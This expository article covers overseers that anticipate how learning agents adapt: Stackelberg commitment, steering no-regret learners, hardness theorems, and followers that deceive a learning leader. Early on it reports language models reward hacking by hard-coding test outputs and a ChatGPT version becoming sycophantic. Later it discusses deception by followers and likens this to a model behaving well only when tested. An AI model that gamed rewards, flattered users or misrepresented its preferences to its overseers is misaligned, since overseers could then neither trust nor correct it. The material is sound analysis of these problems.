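# Overseers that anticipate how the agents they govern will learn

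## What it means for an overseer to anticipate learning

In the study of learning agents, an overseer sets the rules, rewards or checks under which another agent learns. Examples include a company that chooses the rewards used to train a language model, and a bank whose lending rule gives applicants a reason to work on their credit scores. An overseer anticipates learning when it chooses a rule based on how the agent will behave after adapting to it. This idea builds on a 1934 model by the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one side moves first and the other responds. Machine-learning researchers now apply the model to agents that respond by training.

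A rule that works on an agent as it now behaves may fail once the agent has trained under it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models on 950 programming problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The prompt showed the model a few example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or only the examples. Most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong attempts. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer. One such program returned the correct numbers for three particular inputs and zero for nearly everything else. But hard-coding was the behaviour that training amplified until it dominated.

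Inspecting the model beforehand would not have been enough to predict this. In a companion set of problems with a different loophole, Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The same starting model also turned out differently when they changed the order of the problems or the size of the training steps. Commercial products have the same trouble. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often a useful signal, but adding them to the training reward probably helped make a version of ChatGPT flatter its users.

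### The leader's problem

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions or outputs; for a language model, the policy is the model being trained. Its learning rule is the procedure by which it turns experience into changed behaviour. Much of the theory starts from a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward while treating everyone else as fixed. Write θ for the parameters of the policy, r for the overseer's rule, and U(θ, r) for the reward that the policy earns under that rule. A naive learner then repeats the step

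θ ← θ + α ∇U(θ, r),

where ∇U is the direction in which its reward rises fastest and α is the size of the step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a learner of this kind, which takes one step after each match of a repeated game. Language models can be naive in the same sense: the baseline players in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) update their parameters to raise their own returns and treat the opponent as a stationary part of the environment.

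If the rule stays put and learning goes well, the policy settles on a best response, the behaviour that earns a player most given what the other player does. Call it θ*(r). The overseer has an aim of its own, W, and its problem is

max over r of W(θ*(r)), where θ*(r) maximises U(θ, r) over θ.

Problems of this kind are bilevel, meaning that the outer objective depends on the solution of an inner optimisation. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) studies them in general. In game theory, the leader commits first, taking the other player's response into account, and the follower responds. The overseer is usually the leader.

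In this formula the rule affects W only through what the follower learns. Changing a reward does nothing to the outputs that a model produces today, so an overseer that treats the model as fixed has no way to compare two rewards by their consequences. It can only ask which of them scores existing outputs more sensibly, and the programming case shows how far that question can be from the one that matters. (Where the rule itself costs or earns something, as a subsidy does, W depends on r directly as well.)

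The rule can be a whole schedule of payments. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider an authority that announces how much it will pay or charge for each possible action before it knows what the agents prefer. The rule can also be a reward function. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) search for the reward that will make the trained model best fit a set of data. Such problems rarely have exact solutions, but this one can be solved by hand when the data and the model are both Gaussian. The best reward then penalises deviations from the data in inverse proportion to the noise, so it is more lenient when the data are noisier.

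### Commitment in a two-by-two game

A small game shows what the leader gains by accounting for the follower's response. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Top, because it earns one more from Top than from Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader earns 2.

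If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower can see it, the follower does better with Right (1 against 0), and the leader earns 3. The commitment has to be binding. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game with the leader's payoffs one lower and points out that merely announcing Bottom achieves nothing. The leader would gain a unit by going back to Top afterwards, so the follower would ignore the announcement and play Left.

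The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Top with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right as long as p is below one half. Against Right the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it wants the highest p at which the follower still plays Right. At one half the follower is indifferent, and if it chooses Right, the leader earns 3.5. That is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to one strategy to which the follower best responds. The follower must know the probabilities but not see the outcome of the draw before moving. If it saw each outcome first, the leader would again be choosing between plain Top and plain Bottom and could not average more than 3.

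In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through these payoffs and mistakenly credits the whole gain of 1.5 to randomising. Playing Bottom without randomising already gives two thirds of it.

The proviso about ties matters because if the indifferent follower chooses Left, the leader gets 1.5 instead of 3.5, which is less than it would get with no commitment. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, an optimal commitment that mixes will, with probability one, leave the follower another best response that is worse for the leader. A slight shift in the commitment removes the tie and secures nearly the same value, which here is 3.49 at p = 0.49. But the follower's incentive is then very weak, since choosing Left loses it only 0.02 while lowering the leader's payoff by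 2.

### Followers that have settled and followers that are still learning

All of this assumes that the follower immediately plays its best response. A learner reaches that response gradually, so the leader's payoff depends on what the follower does while learning as well as where it ends up.

Suppose the follower is a naive learner that plays Right with probability q. Its expected payoff is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which rises with q at the rate 1 − 2p, so with a step size of 0.1 it adds 0.1 × (1 − 2p) to q after every round until q reaches 1. The leader's expected payoff is 1 + p + 2q. The follower starts at Left, where simultaneous play had put it. It needs 10 rounds to move to Right if the leader plays plain Bottom, but 500 if the leader plays the near-even mixture, because the follower's small incentive to play Right is also a weak learning signal.

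| Leader's commitment | Payoff once the follower has settled | Average over the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom always | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Top 30% of the time | 3.30 | 3.04 |
| Top 49% of the time | 3.49 | 1.69 |
| Bottom for 10 rounds, then Top 49% of the time | 3.49 | 3.33 |

The mixture that is nearly optimal against a settled follower is the worst of the four over 100 rounds, and it does not catch up with plain Bottom until round 1,000. The best of the four changes course once the follower has moved. A leader facing a learner therefore has a different objective, the sum of W(θ) over the policies that the follower passes through. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) likewise score their leader over the whole of the follower's learning.

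Whether a follower counts as settled depends on how fast each side adapts. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to tune their emails to it, and the filter's owner is the leader. If the owner retrains it every few hours while the spammers adapt once a week, sensible spammers write for the filter that will exist after the retraining, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the slower side becomes the leader when the difference in speed is large enough. An overseer can therefore lose the leader's position by reacting too quickly.

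### Four ways to anticipate learning

A leader that knows the follower's learning rule can look one step ahead by replacing θ*(r) with the follower's next policy, θ + α∇U(θ, r), and differentiating W through that update. The gradient then includes the leader's effect on the follower's next step. LOLA, a method of opponent shaping (acting so as to steer another agent's learning), does this. One step may be too few, however. In the game above, while q is strictly between 0 and 1, the leader's payoff after one update changes with p at the rate 1 − 4α, or 0.6 for a step size of 0.1, so the leader would still move towards Top. It would have to look three steps ahead before the rate became negative.

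A leader can also skip the path and differentiate at the settled response. At a best response the follower's gradient is zero, and the leader can work out how θ* must move to keep it at zero when r changes:

dθ*/dr = −(∂²U/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²U/∂θ∂r.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, build the leader's update on this derivative. For followers that learn by gradient steps, they add timescale separation, meaning that the follower learns so much faster than the leader that it nearly settles before the leader moves again. This approach requires the follower's best response to change smoothly with the rule. In the two-by-two game, the best response stays the same until p reaches one half and then flips, so a leader following the derivative would steadily improve its payoff and then cross that threshold without warning. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues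 (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, avoid such jumps by assuming that the follower gets a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, which makes its best response unique and smooth. They also note that earlier methods of this type need the follower's true reward function, which a real leader rarely has, so their method estimates it from observed behaviour.

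Replaying whole learning runs accounts for every step of the learning. Balaguer and colleagues start a fresh follower, let it learn for 50 steps against a fixed leader, add up the leader's returns, adjust the leader and begin again. In one version the leader's update is a meta-gradient, the derivative of an outer objective taken through one or more learning steps of an agent. Mehmood and colleagues show that the error in such a derivative can grow over the early steps even while the learner approaches its solution. Lee and colleagues warn that meta-gradients can explode over long runs, especially when the derivative must also pass through an opponent's learning, so they estimate the direction of improvement from random perturbations instead.

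The last approach treats the follower's response as a black box and searches for a good rule by trial. The overseer tries a rule, lets the follower train, measures W, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The overseer must be able to run the training many times, but it needs no derivative and no knowledge of the follower's reward or learning rule. This approach overlaps with replay, since the second version of Balaguer and colleagues' method replays learning runs under slightly altered leaders and moves towards the alterations that did well.

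### Three questions for the evidence

The evidence on these methods ranges from theorems about small games to records of commercial language models. Three questions apply to all of it: is the method stable, who can exploit whom, and does the method scale?

Stability means that the two sides' updates settle down and that small errors do not ruin the result. Anticipation can help the updates settle. Garrido-Merchán considers two players who each choose one number, x and y, where one earns xy and the other −xy. When both climb their own gradients, they spiral outwards, and in 50 steps their distance from the balance point at zero grows from 0.707 to 0.907. When one of them allows for the other's next step, the distance falls to 0.502. But anticipation may not stop small errors from ruining the result, as the near-even mixture showed.

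An overseer that can steer a naive learner can exploit it, and a learner that understands how its overseer reacts can do the same in return. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back to higher fares. Good results against naive learners therefore don't show that a method can withstand an agent trained to beat it. Lee and colleagues address this by training opponents against their own learned rule and then training the rule further against those opponents.

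How well this approach scales depends largely on how many times the overseer can watch the agent learn with the available compute. In the matrix games of Balaguer and colleagues, the version without derivatives used 256 replays of 50 steps for each of 10,000 updates to the leader, or 128 million follower steps. That takes little compute when a policy consists of five probabilities. Deng and colleagues needed about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 training runs, on models of at most four billion parameters. At that rate, 256 replays for a single update would take about 7,000 GPU-hours.

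## Theorems on steering a learner whose rule is known

A leader that knows how its follower learns can give up reward now to influence what the follower does later. The clearest results on how much the leader can gain this way are for a simple setting. Two players, each with a short list of actions, repeat the same game for T rounds, and the leader knows both players' payoffs and the follower's learning rule. The amount the leader can earn depends mostly on which kind of regret the follower avoids.

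### Three kinds of learner

A learner's regret is how much more reward it would have earned by playing the same action in every round, using whichever action would have earned the most overall. The comparison holds the other player's moves fixed, so it ignores how that player would have reacted to different behaviour. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

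Fictitious play, the most obvious learning rule, fails this test. It picks whichever action would have had the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a case with two actions in which the one it picks always has a payoff of 0 and the other has a payoff of 1. The learner's total payoff is 0, although either action alone would have had a payoff of 1 in about half the rounds. Every rule that doesn't randomise has this weakness. Multiplicative weights avoids it by giving each action a weight that grows with the action's payoffs and picking actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. For payoffs between 0 and 1, k actions and n rounds, its average regret is at most 2√(ln k / n). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.017.

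Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. More exactly, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based learner plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. The totals weight payoffs from all past rounds equally.

A no-swap-regret learner passes a stricter test than an ordinary no-regret learner. For each action it plays, no other action would have earned noticeably more in the rounds where it played that action. An ordinary no-regret learner only has to do nearly as well as it would have by playing any single action in every round. The stricter property is not hard to get, since Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

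### What a leader can secure against any no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds. The only condition is that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions matches or beats whatever the leader plays. The leader only has to repeat one fixed mixture of actions while the learner gradually finds the best response.

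The difficulty is again the tie at the optimal commitment, since a no-regret guarantee does not determine how an indifferent learner will choose. The proof therefore changes the commitment slightly to break the tie. Let α be the optimal commitment and b the response the leader wants. Because b is not weakly dominated, some mixture α′ makes b better than every alternative by a margin κ. The leader plays α with weight 1 − δ and α′ with weight δ, so any action other than b now earns the learner at least δκ less per round than b would. If the learner's total regret is at most R, it can play those actions in at most R/(δκ) rounds. R grows more slowly than T, so these rounds become a vanishing share of the game.

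In the two-by-two game of the previous section, α is the even mixture of Top and Bottom, b is Right, α′ is Bottom, and κ is 1. Setting δ to 0.02 gives the earlier commitment worth 3.49, but the margin is then only 0.02, so the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. Against a learner using multiplicative weights over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound allows about 8,300 rounds of Left. The leader is therefore guaranteed only 1.82 per round, less than the 2 it gets without commitment.

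A leader with 10,000 rounds should accept a lower maximum payoff in order to give the learner a stronger incentive. If it plays Top 37% of the time, the same bound guarantees it 3.24. With a million rounds, it can play Top 46% of the time and guarantee about 3.42. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. If the leader knows only that the learner's total regret stays below some f(T), the leader's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value is of order √(T·f(T)), and no method can do much better against every such learner. For multiplicative weights, f(T) grows like √T, so the shortfall per round falls only as the fourth root of the number of rounds, and a hundred times as many rounds makes it about three times smaller.

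A player can often do better by committing to a strategy than by learning. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that when two players both use no-swap-regret rules, at least one of them would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg commitment in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium.

### When the leader can get no more

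Deng, Schneider and Sivan also identify three situations in which a leader cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, no matter how it varies its play.

Constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, are the simplest case. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would from the best fixed reply to the leader's average play, and any gain for the learner is an equal loss for the leader.

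The limit holds in every game against a no-swap-regret learner. Over the rounds in which the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the leader's average mixture in those rounds, or the learner would have swap regret. So the leader is in effect committing to that mixture while the learner best responds, and no such commitment is worth more than the Stackelberg value.

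The limit also holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because such a learner has no swap regret. The possible swaps are replacing everything with the first action, replacing everything with the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, and a no-regret learner keeps both gains small.

This last result applies to the two-by-two game, so no schedule can average more than 3.5 in the long run. A simple schedule reaches that bound. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever action has the higher past total, starting with Right. The leader plays Bottom for 500 rounds and then Top for 500. In the first half, Right accumulates 500 points while Left stays at 0, and the leader earns 3 a round. In the second half, Left gains a point a round but doesn't catch up with Right until the end. The learner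 therefore stays on Right throughout, so the leader earns 4 a round in this half and averages 3.5 overall. The learner has no regret, since it earns 500, the same as it would have earned from always playing Left or always playing Right.

This schedule relies on the learner to break a tie in the leader's favour only at the start, but it also relies on the learner having a long memory. The naive gradient learner of the previous section carries forward only its current probability of playing Right, and it returns to Left within ten rounds of the switch to Top. Against this learner, 50 rounds of Bottom followed by 50 of Top earn the leader an average of 2.50 per round, compared with 2.89 for playing Bottom throughout. A leader that isn't sure which of these two learners it faces could play Bottom for ten rounds and then alternate between Top and Bottom, which averages 3.25 over 100 rounds against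 the gradient learner and 3.45 against the one that follows past totals.

### Exceeding the Stackelberg value

When the learner has three actions, a leader can sometimes do strictly better than any commitment would allow. Deng, Schneider and Sivan give the following game, again with the leader's payoff first. In their version, the learner's payoff for Left against Top is a small positive number, which is set to 0.01 here.

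| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader wants Bottom and Right, which gives it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the leader loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the leader more than 0 on average.

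Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that picks the action with the highest past total and starts on Left. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, and the leader has earned nothing. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the learner's best action in every round, but its total stays below zero until the last round, so the learner stays on Right. The leader earns 2 in each of these 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 over all 1,000. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that this schedule earns about 1 per round against every mean-based learner.

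The learner ends with no regret. It has earned 0 in total, the same as if it had played only Middle or only Right, while playing only Left would have lost 495. Its swap regret is large, however, because Middle would have earned 495 in the rounds when the learner played Right. As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it plays that action. Soon after it moves to Right, the record for Right shows that Middle would have earned a point a round, and Middle's earlier deficit no longer protects the leader.

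So the no-regret property does not prevent exploitation. The earliest example came from auctions. Hartline credits Braverman and colleagues (2018) with showing that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the buyer's full surplus, which is more than a monopolist could get from a buyer who best responds. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) reports that Mansour and colleagues later showed that only no-swap-regret learners always limit the leader to the Stackelberg value.

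Even they are protected only in the long run. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the leader can earn r/ε per round from a learner whose average swap regret is r, where ε is the small amount that the learner loses by playing the leader's preferred action. If ε is 0.01, the leader can still earn 0.5 per round after the learner's swap regret has fallen to 0.005. And when the learner has private information about its own type, avoiding ordinary swap regret is not enough to protect it.

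Brown and colleagues worked out the most that a leader could earn from any no-regret learner. This maximum is the solution of a linear program and can be computed quickly. But the leader may reach it only with a learner designed to cooperate, and in some games the leader can earn no more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner, even though the maximum is higher.

### The cost of planning

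Finding the best fixed commitment is easy when the leader knows both payoff tables. For each of the learner's actions, the leader solves a linear program to find the best mixture that makes that action a best response, then picks the best of these mixtures. Finding the best schedule is much harder.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan recast the scheduling task as a control problem. A mean-based learner responds to its past totals, so those totals describe its state closely enough to predict its next move. Each action by the leader moves the state, and the learner's behaviour changes when the state enters a region where another action has the highest total. They conjectured that a path through a small number of regions is always enough, but had no method for finding the best one.

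Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis gave the first evidence that no fast general method exists. They showed that planning against fictitious play is hard by encoding the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route can visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They acknowledged two limits. Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, and the proof shows only that it is hard to distinguish a total reward of T from one of T − 1, so it does not rule out a fast method for a planner willing to lose one point over the whole game.

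Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limits. They prove that a fast planner facing a learner that uses multiplicative weights must lose cT, a fixed amount c per round. This holds even when the learner changes very slowly, with a step size of 1/T^0.99, and when the number of actions is only a small power of T. The proof starts from a travelling-salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2, where even getting within 0.18% of the shortest tour is hard.

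The planner in that result had to choose a single action in every round, which left open whether mixing would help, since mixing makes the one-shot commitment easy to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that it doesn't. A planner that may mix in every round still loses a fixed amount per round, even compared with the best unmixed schedule. The result covers every mean-based learner with a fixed, non-random update rule whose γ shrinks fast enough.

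The proof turns a graph into a game. An independent set is a group of points with no two joined by an edge, and it is hard to tell graphs with a large independent set from graphs with only small ones. For each point v, the leader has one action that activates v and another that harvests it. The learner has a matching action b(v), and the leader scores 1 only by harvesting v while the learner plays b(v). The learner also has "alarm" actions, which give the leader a score of 0.

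On a graph with ten points, the leader begins with 1,000 rounds of a setup action, which lowers the past total of every b(v) to −100 and of every alarm to −150. It then activates one point for 150 rounds, which raises the total for that point's b(v) to 50, above all other totals. Each round of harvesting earns the leader a payoff of 1 and lowers that total by 1, so the leader earns about 50 before the total returns to zero. It can then do the same with another point.

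Every edge has an alarm too, and activating either end raises it. Activating one end for 150 rounds raises the alarm from −150 to 0, which does no harm, but activating both raises it to 150, well above 50, and the learner then plays the alarm during the harvest. The leader therefore gets its full reward only from points that no edge joins, so the best schedule reveals a large independent set if there is one. Mixing actions doesn't avoid this, because the learner's totals depend on how much of each action the leader has played, whether in whole rounds or in fractions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give a procedure that extracts an independent set from those amounts.

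All three hardness results hold unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. A planner that was fast on every game would also quickly solve the graph problem above, and through it every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

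In Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's theorem, the unavoidable loss c is 1/(24r) per round, where r is a whole number of at least 2 that comes from the graph problem. On payoffs between 0 and 1, c is therefore at most about 0.02, but the rewards in these games are small as well. When the graph has a large independent set, the schedule described above earns about 1/(6r) per round, which is four times c. A fixed commitment earns at most 1/(2N) per round, where N is the number of points in the graph, so its reward becomes tiny as the graph grows. Nearly all the reward in these games comes from changing course at the right moments, which a fast planner cannot reliably find.

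### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a zero-sum game, the leader does not need to plan ahead. Each round, it can work out the learner's next mixture from the known rule and play the best reply. Each reply earns at least the value of the game, which is what the leader could secure against a perfect opponent. The learner's regret bound prevents any schedule from earning much more than that in total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that this round-by-round strategy falls behind the best schedule by no more than the learner's regret.

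A leader can still gain a little in a zero-sum game by anticipating the learner's updates. In matching pennies, the leader wins a point if the two coins match and loses one if they don't. Against a multiplicative-weights learner, the leader can gain by alternating tails and heads. The learner starts out equally likely to play either side. After seeing tails, it leans towards heads, which would beat tails, but the leader then plays heads and is more likely to match. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis calculate a gain of tanh(η)/2 per round for a learner with step size η, or about 0.05 when η is 0.1. If the learner instead adjusts continuously, they prove that playing the same mixed strategy every round is optimal for the leader in any zero-sum game, and that standard methods compute that strategy efficiently. However, few overseers are in a zero-sum game with the agents they govern, and the hardness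 results apply once the two sides share some interests.

### Unknown payoffs and several learners

A leader that doesn't know what the learner wants has to find out by watching it. Zhang and colleagues show that this can be impossible even if only two candidates are left. They construct two games with the same payoffs for the leader and different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner will cost it a fixed amount per round, compared with the Stackelberg value, in one of the two games. The learner can afford to give little away, because "no regret" leaves it a budget of poor moves that grows with T. (A follower may also misrepresent its preferences on purpose, which the next section takes up.)

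The problem becomes tractable again when the leader knows more about the update rule. Suppose both players have two actions and each update raises the learner's payoff against the leader's latest mixture, as it does for the naive gradient learner. The leader can then tell from each update which action the learner prefers against that mixture. In the two-by-two game, the leader could play Top half the time, then a quarter or three quarters of the time depending on the update, and keep halving the interval. Seven trials would locate the learner's switching point to within 0.01, and the leader could then commit to a mixture just past that point, on the side where the learner prefers the action the leader wants.

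Zhang and colleagues' second case allows more actions. The learner uses mirror ascent, with step sizes and other settings that the leader knows. The leader can infer the learner's payoffs by playing each of its own actions many times and observing how the learner's action probabilities change, even with some noise. Both methods require the leader to see these probabilities, which the learner's individual actions reveal only slowly.

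The learner's memory makes this kind of exploration slow. Brown and colleagues construct games where finding a near-optimal commitment takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. To discover how the mean-based learner responds to an action, the leader must play that action until it dominates the learner's history. If the action had to fill 90% of the history each time, every trial would make the history ten times longer, and the tenth trial would take a billion times as long as the first. Learners that adapt to recent conditions, such as those using online gradient descent, avoid this problem. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) still starts from the exponential gap.

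A leader might look only for a commitment that small changes don't improve. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe work by Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang that finds one by making small adjustments to past play. Under some assumptions about the game, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the game's size for any fixed accuracy, but grows exponentially as the leader asks for more accuracy.

Most of these theorems concern a single learner. When there are several, each also adapts to the others, so they still face a game among themselves after the leader's behaviour is fixed. If they all have no regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by switching to one fixed action. A game can have many of these equilibria, so the leader may know the range of possible averages without knowing which one its rule will produce.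 The learners' behaviour may also never settle. Hartline describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep replying to each other's last move cycle through the same six pairs of actions for ever, although their average play converges.

More is possible when the game has a convenient structure. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman cite auction research in which a seller takes nearly all the available gains from several no-regret buyers at once. They also cite work on guiding groups of learners towards a particular equilibrium.

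### From small games to neural networks

A neural network trained by gradient descent violates several assumptions of these theorems, which describe a learner with a short list of actions and a total of past rewards for each. A language model has an astronomical number of possible outputs, and training changes parameters that all of them share, so rewarding one output also changes the probabilities of others that have never been rewarded. A leader cannot plan by tracking a small set of totals, because no such set fully describes the learner's state.

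The no-regret guarantee may also fail for a neural network. It usually requires the learner's payoff to be a simple function of what the learner adjusts, such as the probabilities of a few actions. A neural network's reward is a complicated function of its parameters, so gradient steps can stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies. A network that almost never tries an action also gets little evidence about that action's reward. A leader facing such a learner is therefore not automatically guaranteed roughly the Stackelberg value, and the limit on what the leader can take from the learner does not automatically hold either.

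It is also not obvious that such a network would be mean-based. Its parameters depend on its whole training, but old rewards don't keep equal weight in any simple sense, and a few recent updates may undo the effect of many earlier ones. This can matter a lot, since in the two-by-two game the schedule that earns 3.5 from a learner with a perfect memory earns 2.5 from the gradient learner. Even for this simple kind of learner, general questions remain open. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list two about projected gradient descent, in which the learner adjusts its probabilities directly and keeps them within their allowed range. They ask whether a leader can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value from it, and whether efficient planning against it is possible in arbitrary games.

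The hardness theorems also assume that the leader can predict the learner exactly. When an overseer's results depend on the order of the training problems, as in the programming experiments described earlier, the overseer has to predict the learner before planning how to steer it.

Worst-case hardness means only that no fast method succeeds on every game, so planning may still be easy in the games an overseer meets. The games in the proofs are artificial, with payoffs tuned so that the alarms go off at exactly the right totals, and their size grows with the length of play. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman point to efficient methods for two-by-two zero-sum games against multiplicative weights and for learners with a small, bounded memory. The schedule for the two-by-two game above took a few lines of arithmetic. Trying some plausible schedules and keeping the best might work well in many larger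 games, though without a guarantee of being near the optimum. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ask whether adding a little random noise to the payoffs would be enough to make good schedules easy to find, which is still an open question.

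## Theorems on followers that look ahead

A leader that does not know what its follower wants can try several commitments and watch how the follower responds. But those responses determine the rule the follower will face afterwards. A naive learner ignores this and improves its present reward, while a follower that looks ahead may accept a lower reward during the trials to get a better rule later.

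### Imitative deception

Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game doesn't know the follower's payoffs. An honest follower plays Left when Top is more likely and Right when Bottom is more likely, so the leader soon finds the switching point and commits to a nearly even mixture of the two rows. The leader then earns about 3.5 and the follower about 0.5.

Now suppose the follower plays Left whatever the leader does. The leader concludes that the follower always prefers Left, stops trying to induce Right and plays Top. The leader earns 2, the same as without commitment, and the follower earns 1. By lying, the follower loses a point whenever the leader tries plain Bottom, because Left then earns 0 and Right would have earned 1. But it gains half a point in every later round, so two later rounds make up for one such trial.

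*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies imitative deception, in which a follower consistently behaves as one with different payoffs would. A leader that sees only behaviour can't tell the two apart. The deceiver doesn't need to know which rounds are trials, unlike a language model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

A follower's deception can also help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, but each loses less by defecting, whatever the other does. A leader facing an honest follower therefore defects, and both lose 2. If the follower acts as if it valued mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both lose 1.

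### How far a follower can push the leader

The leader's maximin value is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the two-by-two game this value is 2, which the leader gets by playing Top when the follower plays Left. Deception cannot push the leader's payoff below this value, because the leader can always choose the commitment that guarantees it.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the only limit on a deceptive follower is that the leader must get at least its maximin value. For any commitment by the leader and response by the follower that together meet this condition, some set of false payoffs makes the commitment look optimal to the leader, with that response as the follower's best reply. Roughly, the follower acts as though it would respond harmfully to any commitment it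 dislikes. In one of the paper's examples, deception raises the follower's payoff from α to 1, where α can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The follower can find its best lie quickly. For each of its own actions, it solves a linear program that maximises its true payoff while leaving the leader at least the maximin value. It then picks the best of these outcomes and constructs false payoffs that lead to it. If several commitments would look equally good to the leader, the follower can adjust the lie to leave only one, giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its true payoff. This adjustment requires the leader to have a single best action against each of the follower's actions.

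In the two-by-two game, this calculation gives a second lie that is almost as good for the follower as the first. The follower can act as if Left against Top were worth 99 instead of 1, and so choose Right only when the leader plays Top at most 1% of the time. The leader then plays Top 1% of the time and earns 3.01, while the follower earns 0.99. The leader loses about 0.5 from this lie, compared with 1.5 from the first.

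In a security game, a defender divides guards among several targets, and an attacker who knows the probability that each target is guarded chooses where to attack. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from attacking A or 1 from attacking B if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded.

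The defender's best commitment is to guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target, and the defender loses 0.25 on average if A is attacked. But if the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker can then attack A and expect 1.5, which doubles the defender's average loss to 0.5.

The even division is the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in any security game of this type, steering the defender to a maximin strategy is one of the attacker's best deceptions. The attacker wants as little protection as possible on the target it plans to attack, but less protection also lowers the defender's payoff from the attack, and that payoff can't fall below the maximin value. The lowest protection the attacker can get is therefore the level at which an attack gives the defender exactly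 that value, or no protection if the defender would get more than that even with the target unguarded. The maximin strategy can set every target to its minimum level at once.

If the maximin strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal deception leads the defender to play that strategy. The defender could have computed it without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing by trying to learn.

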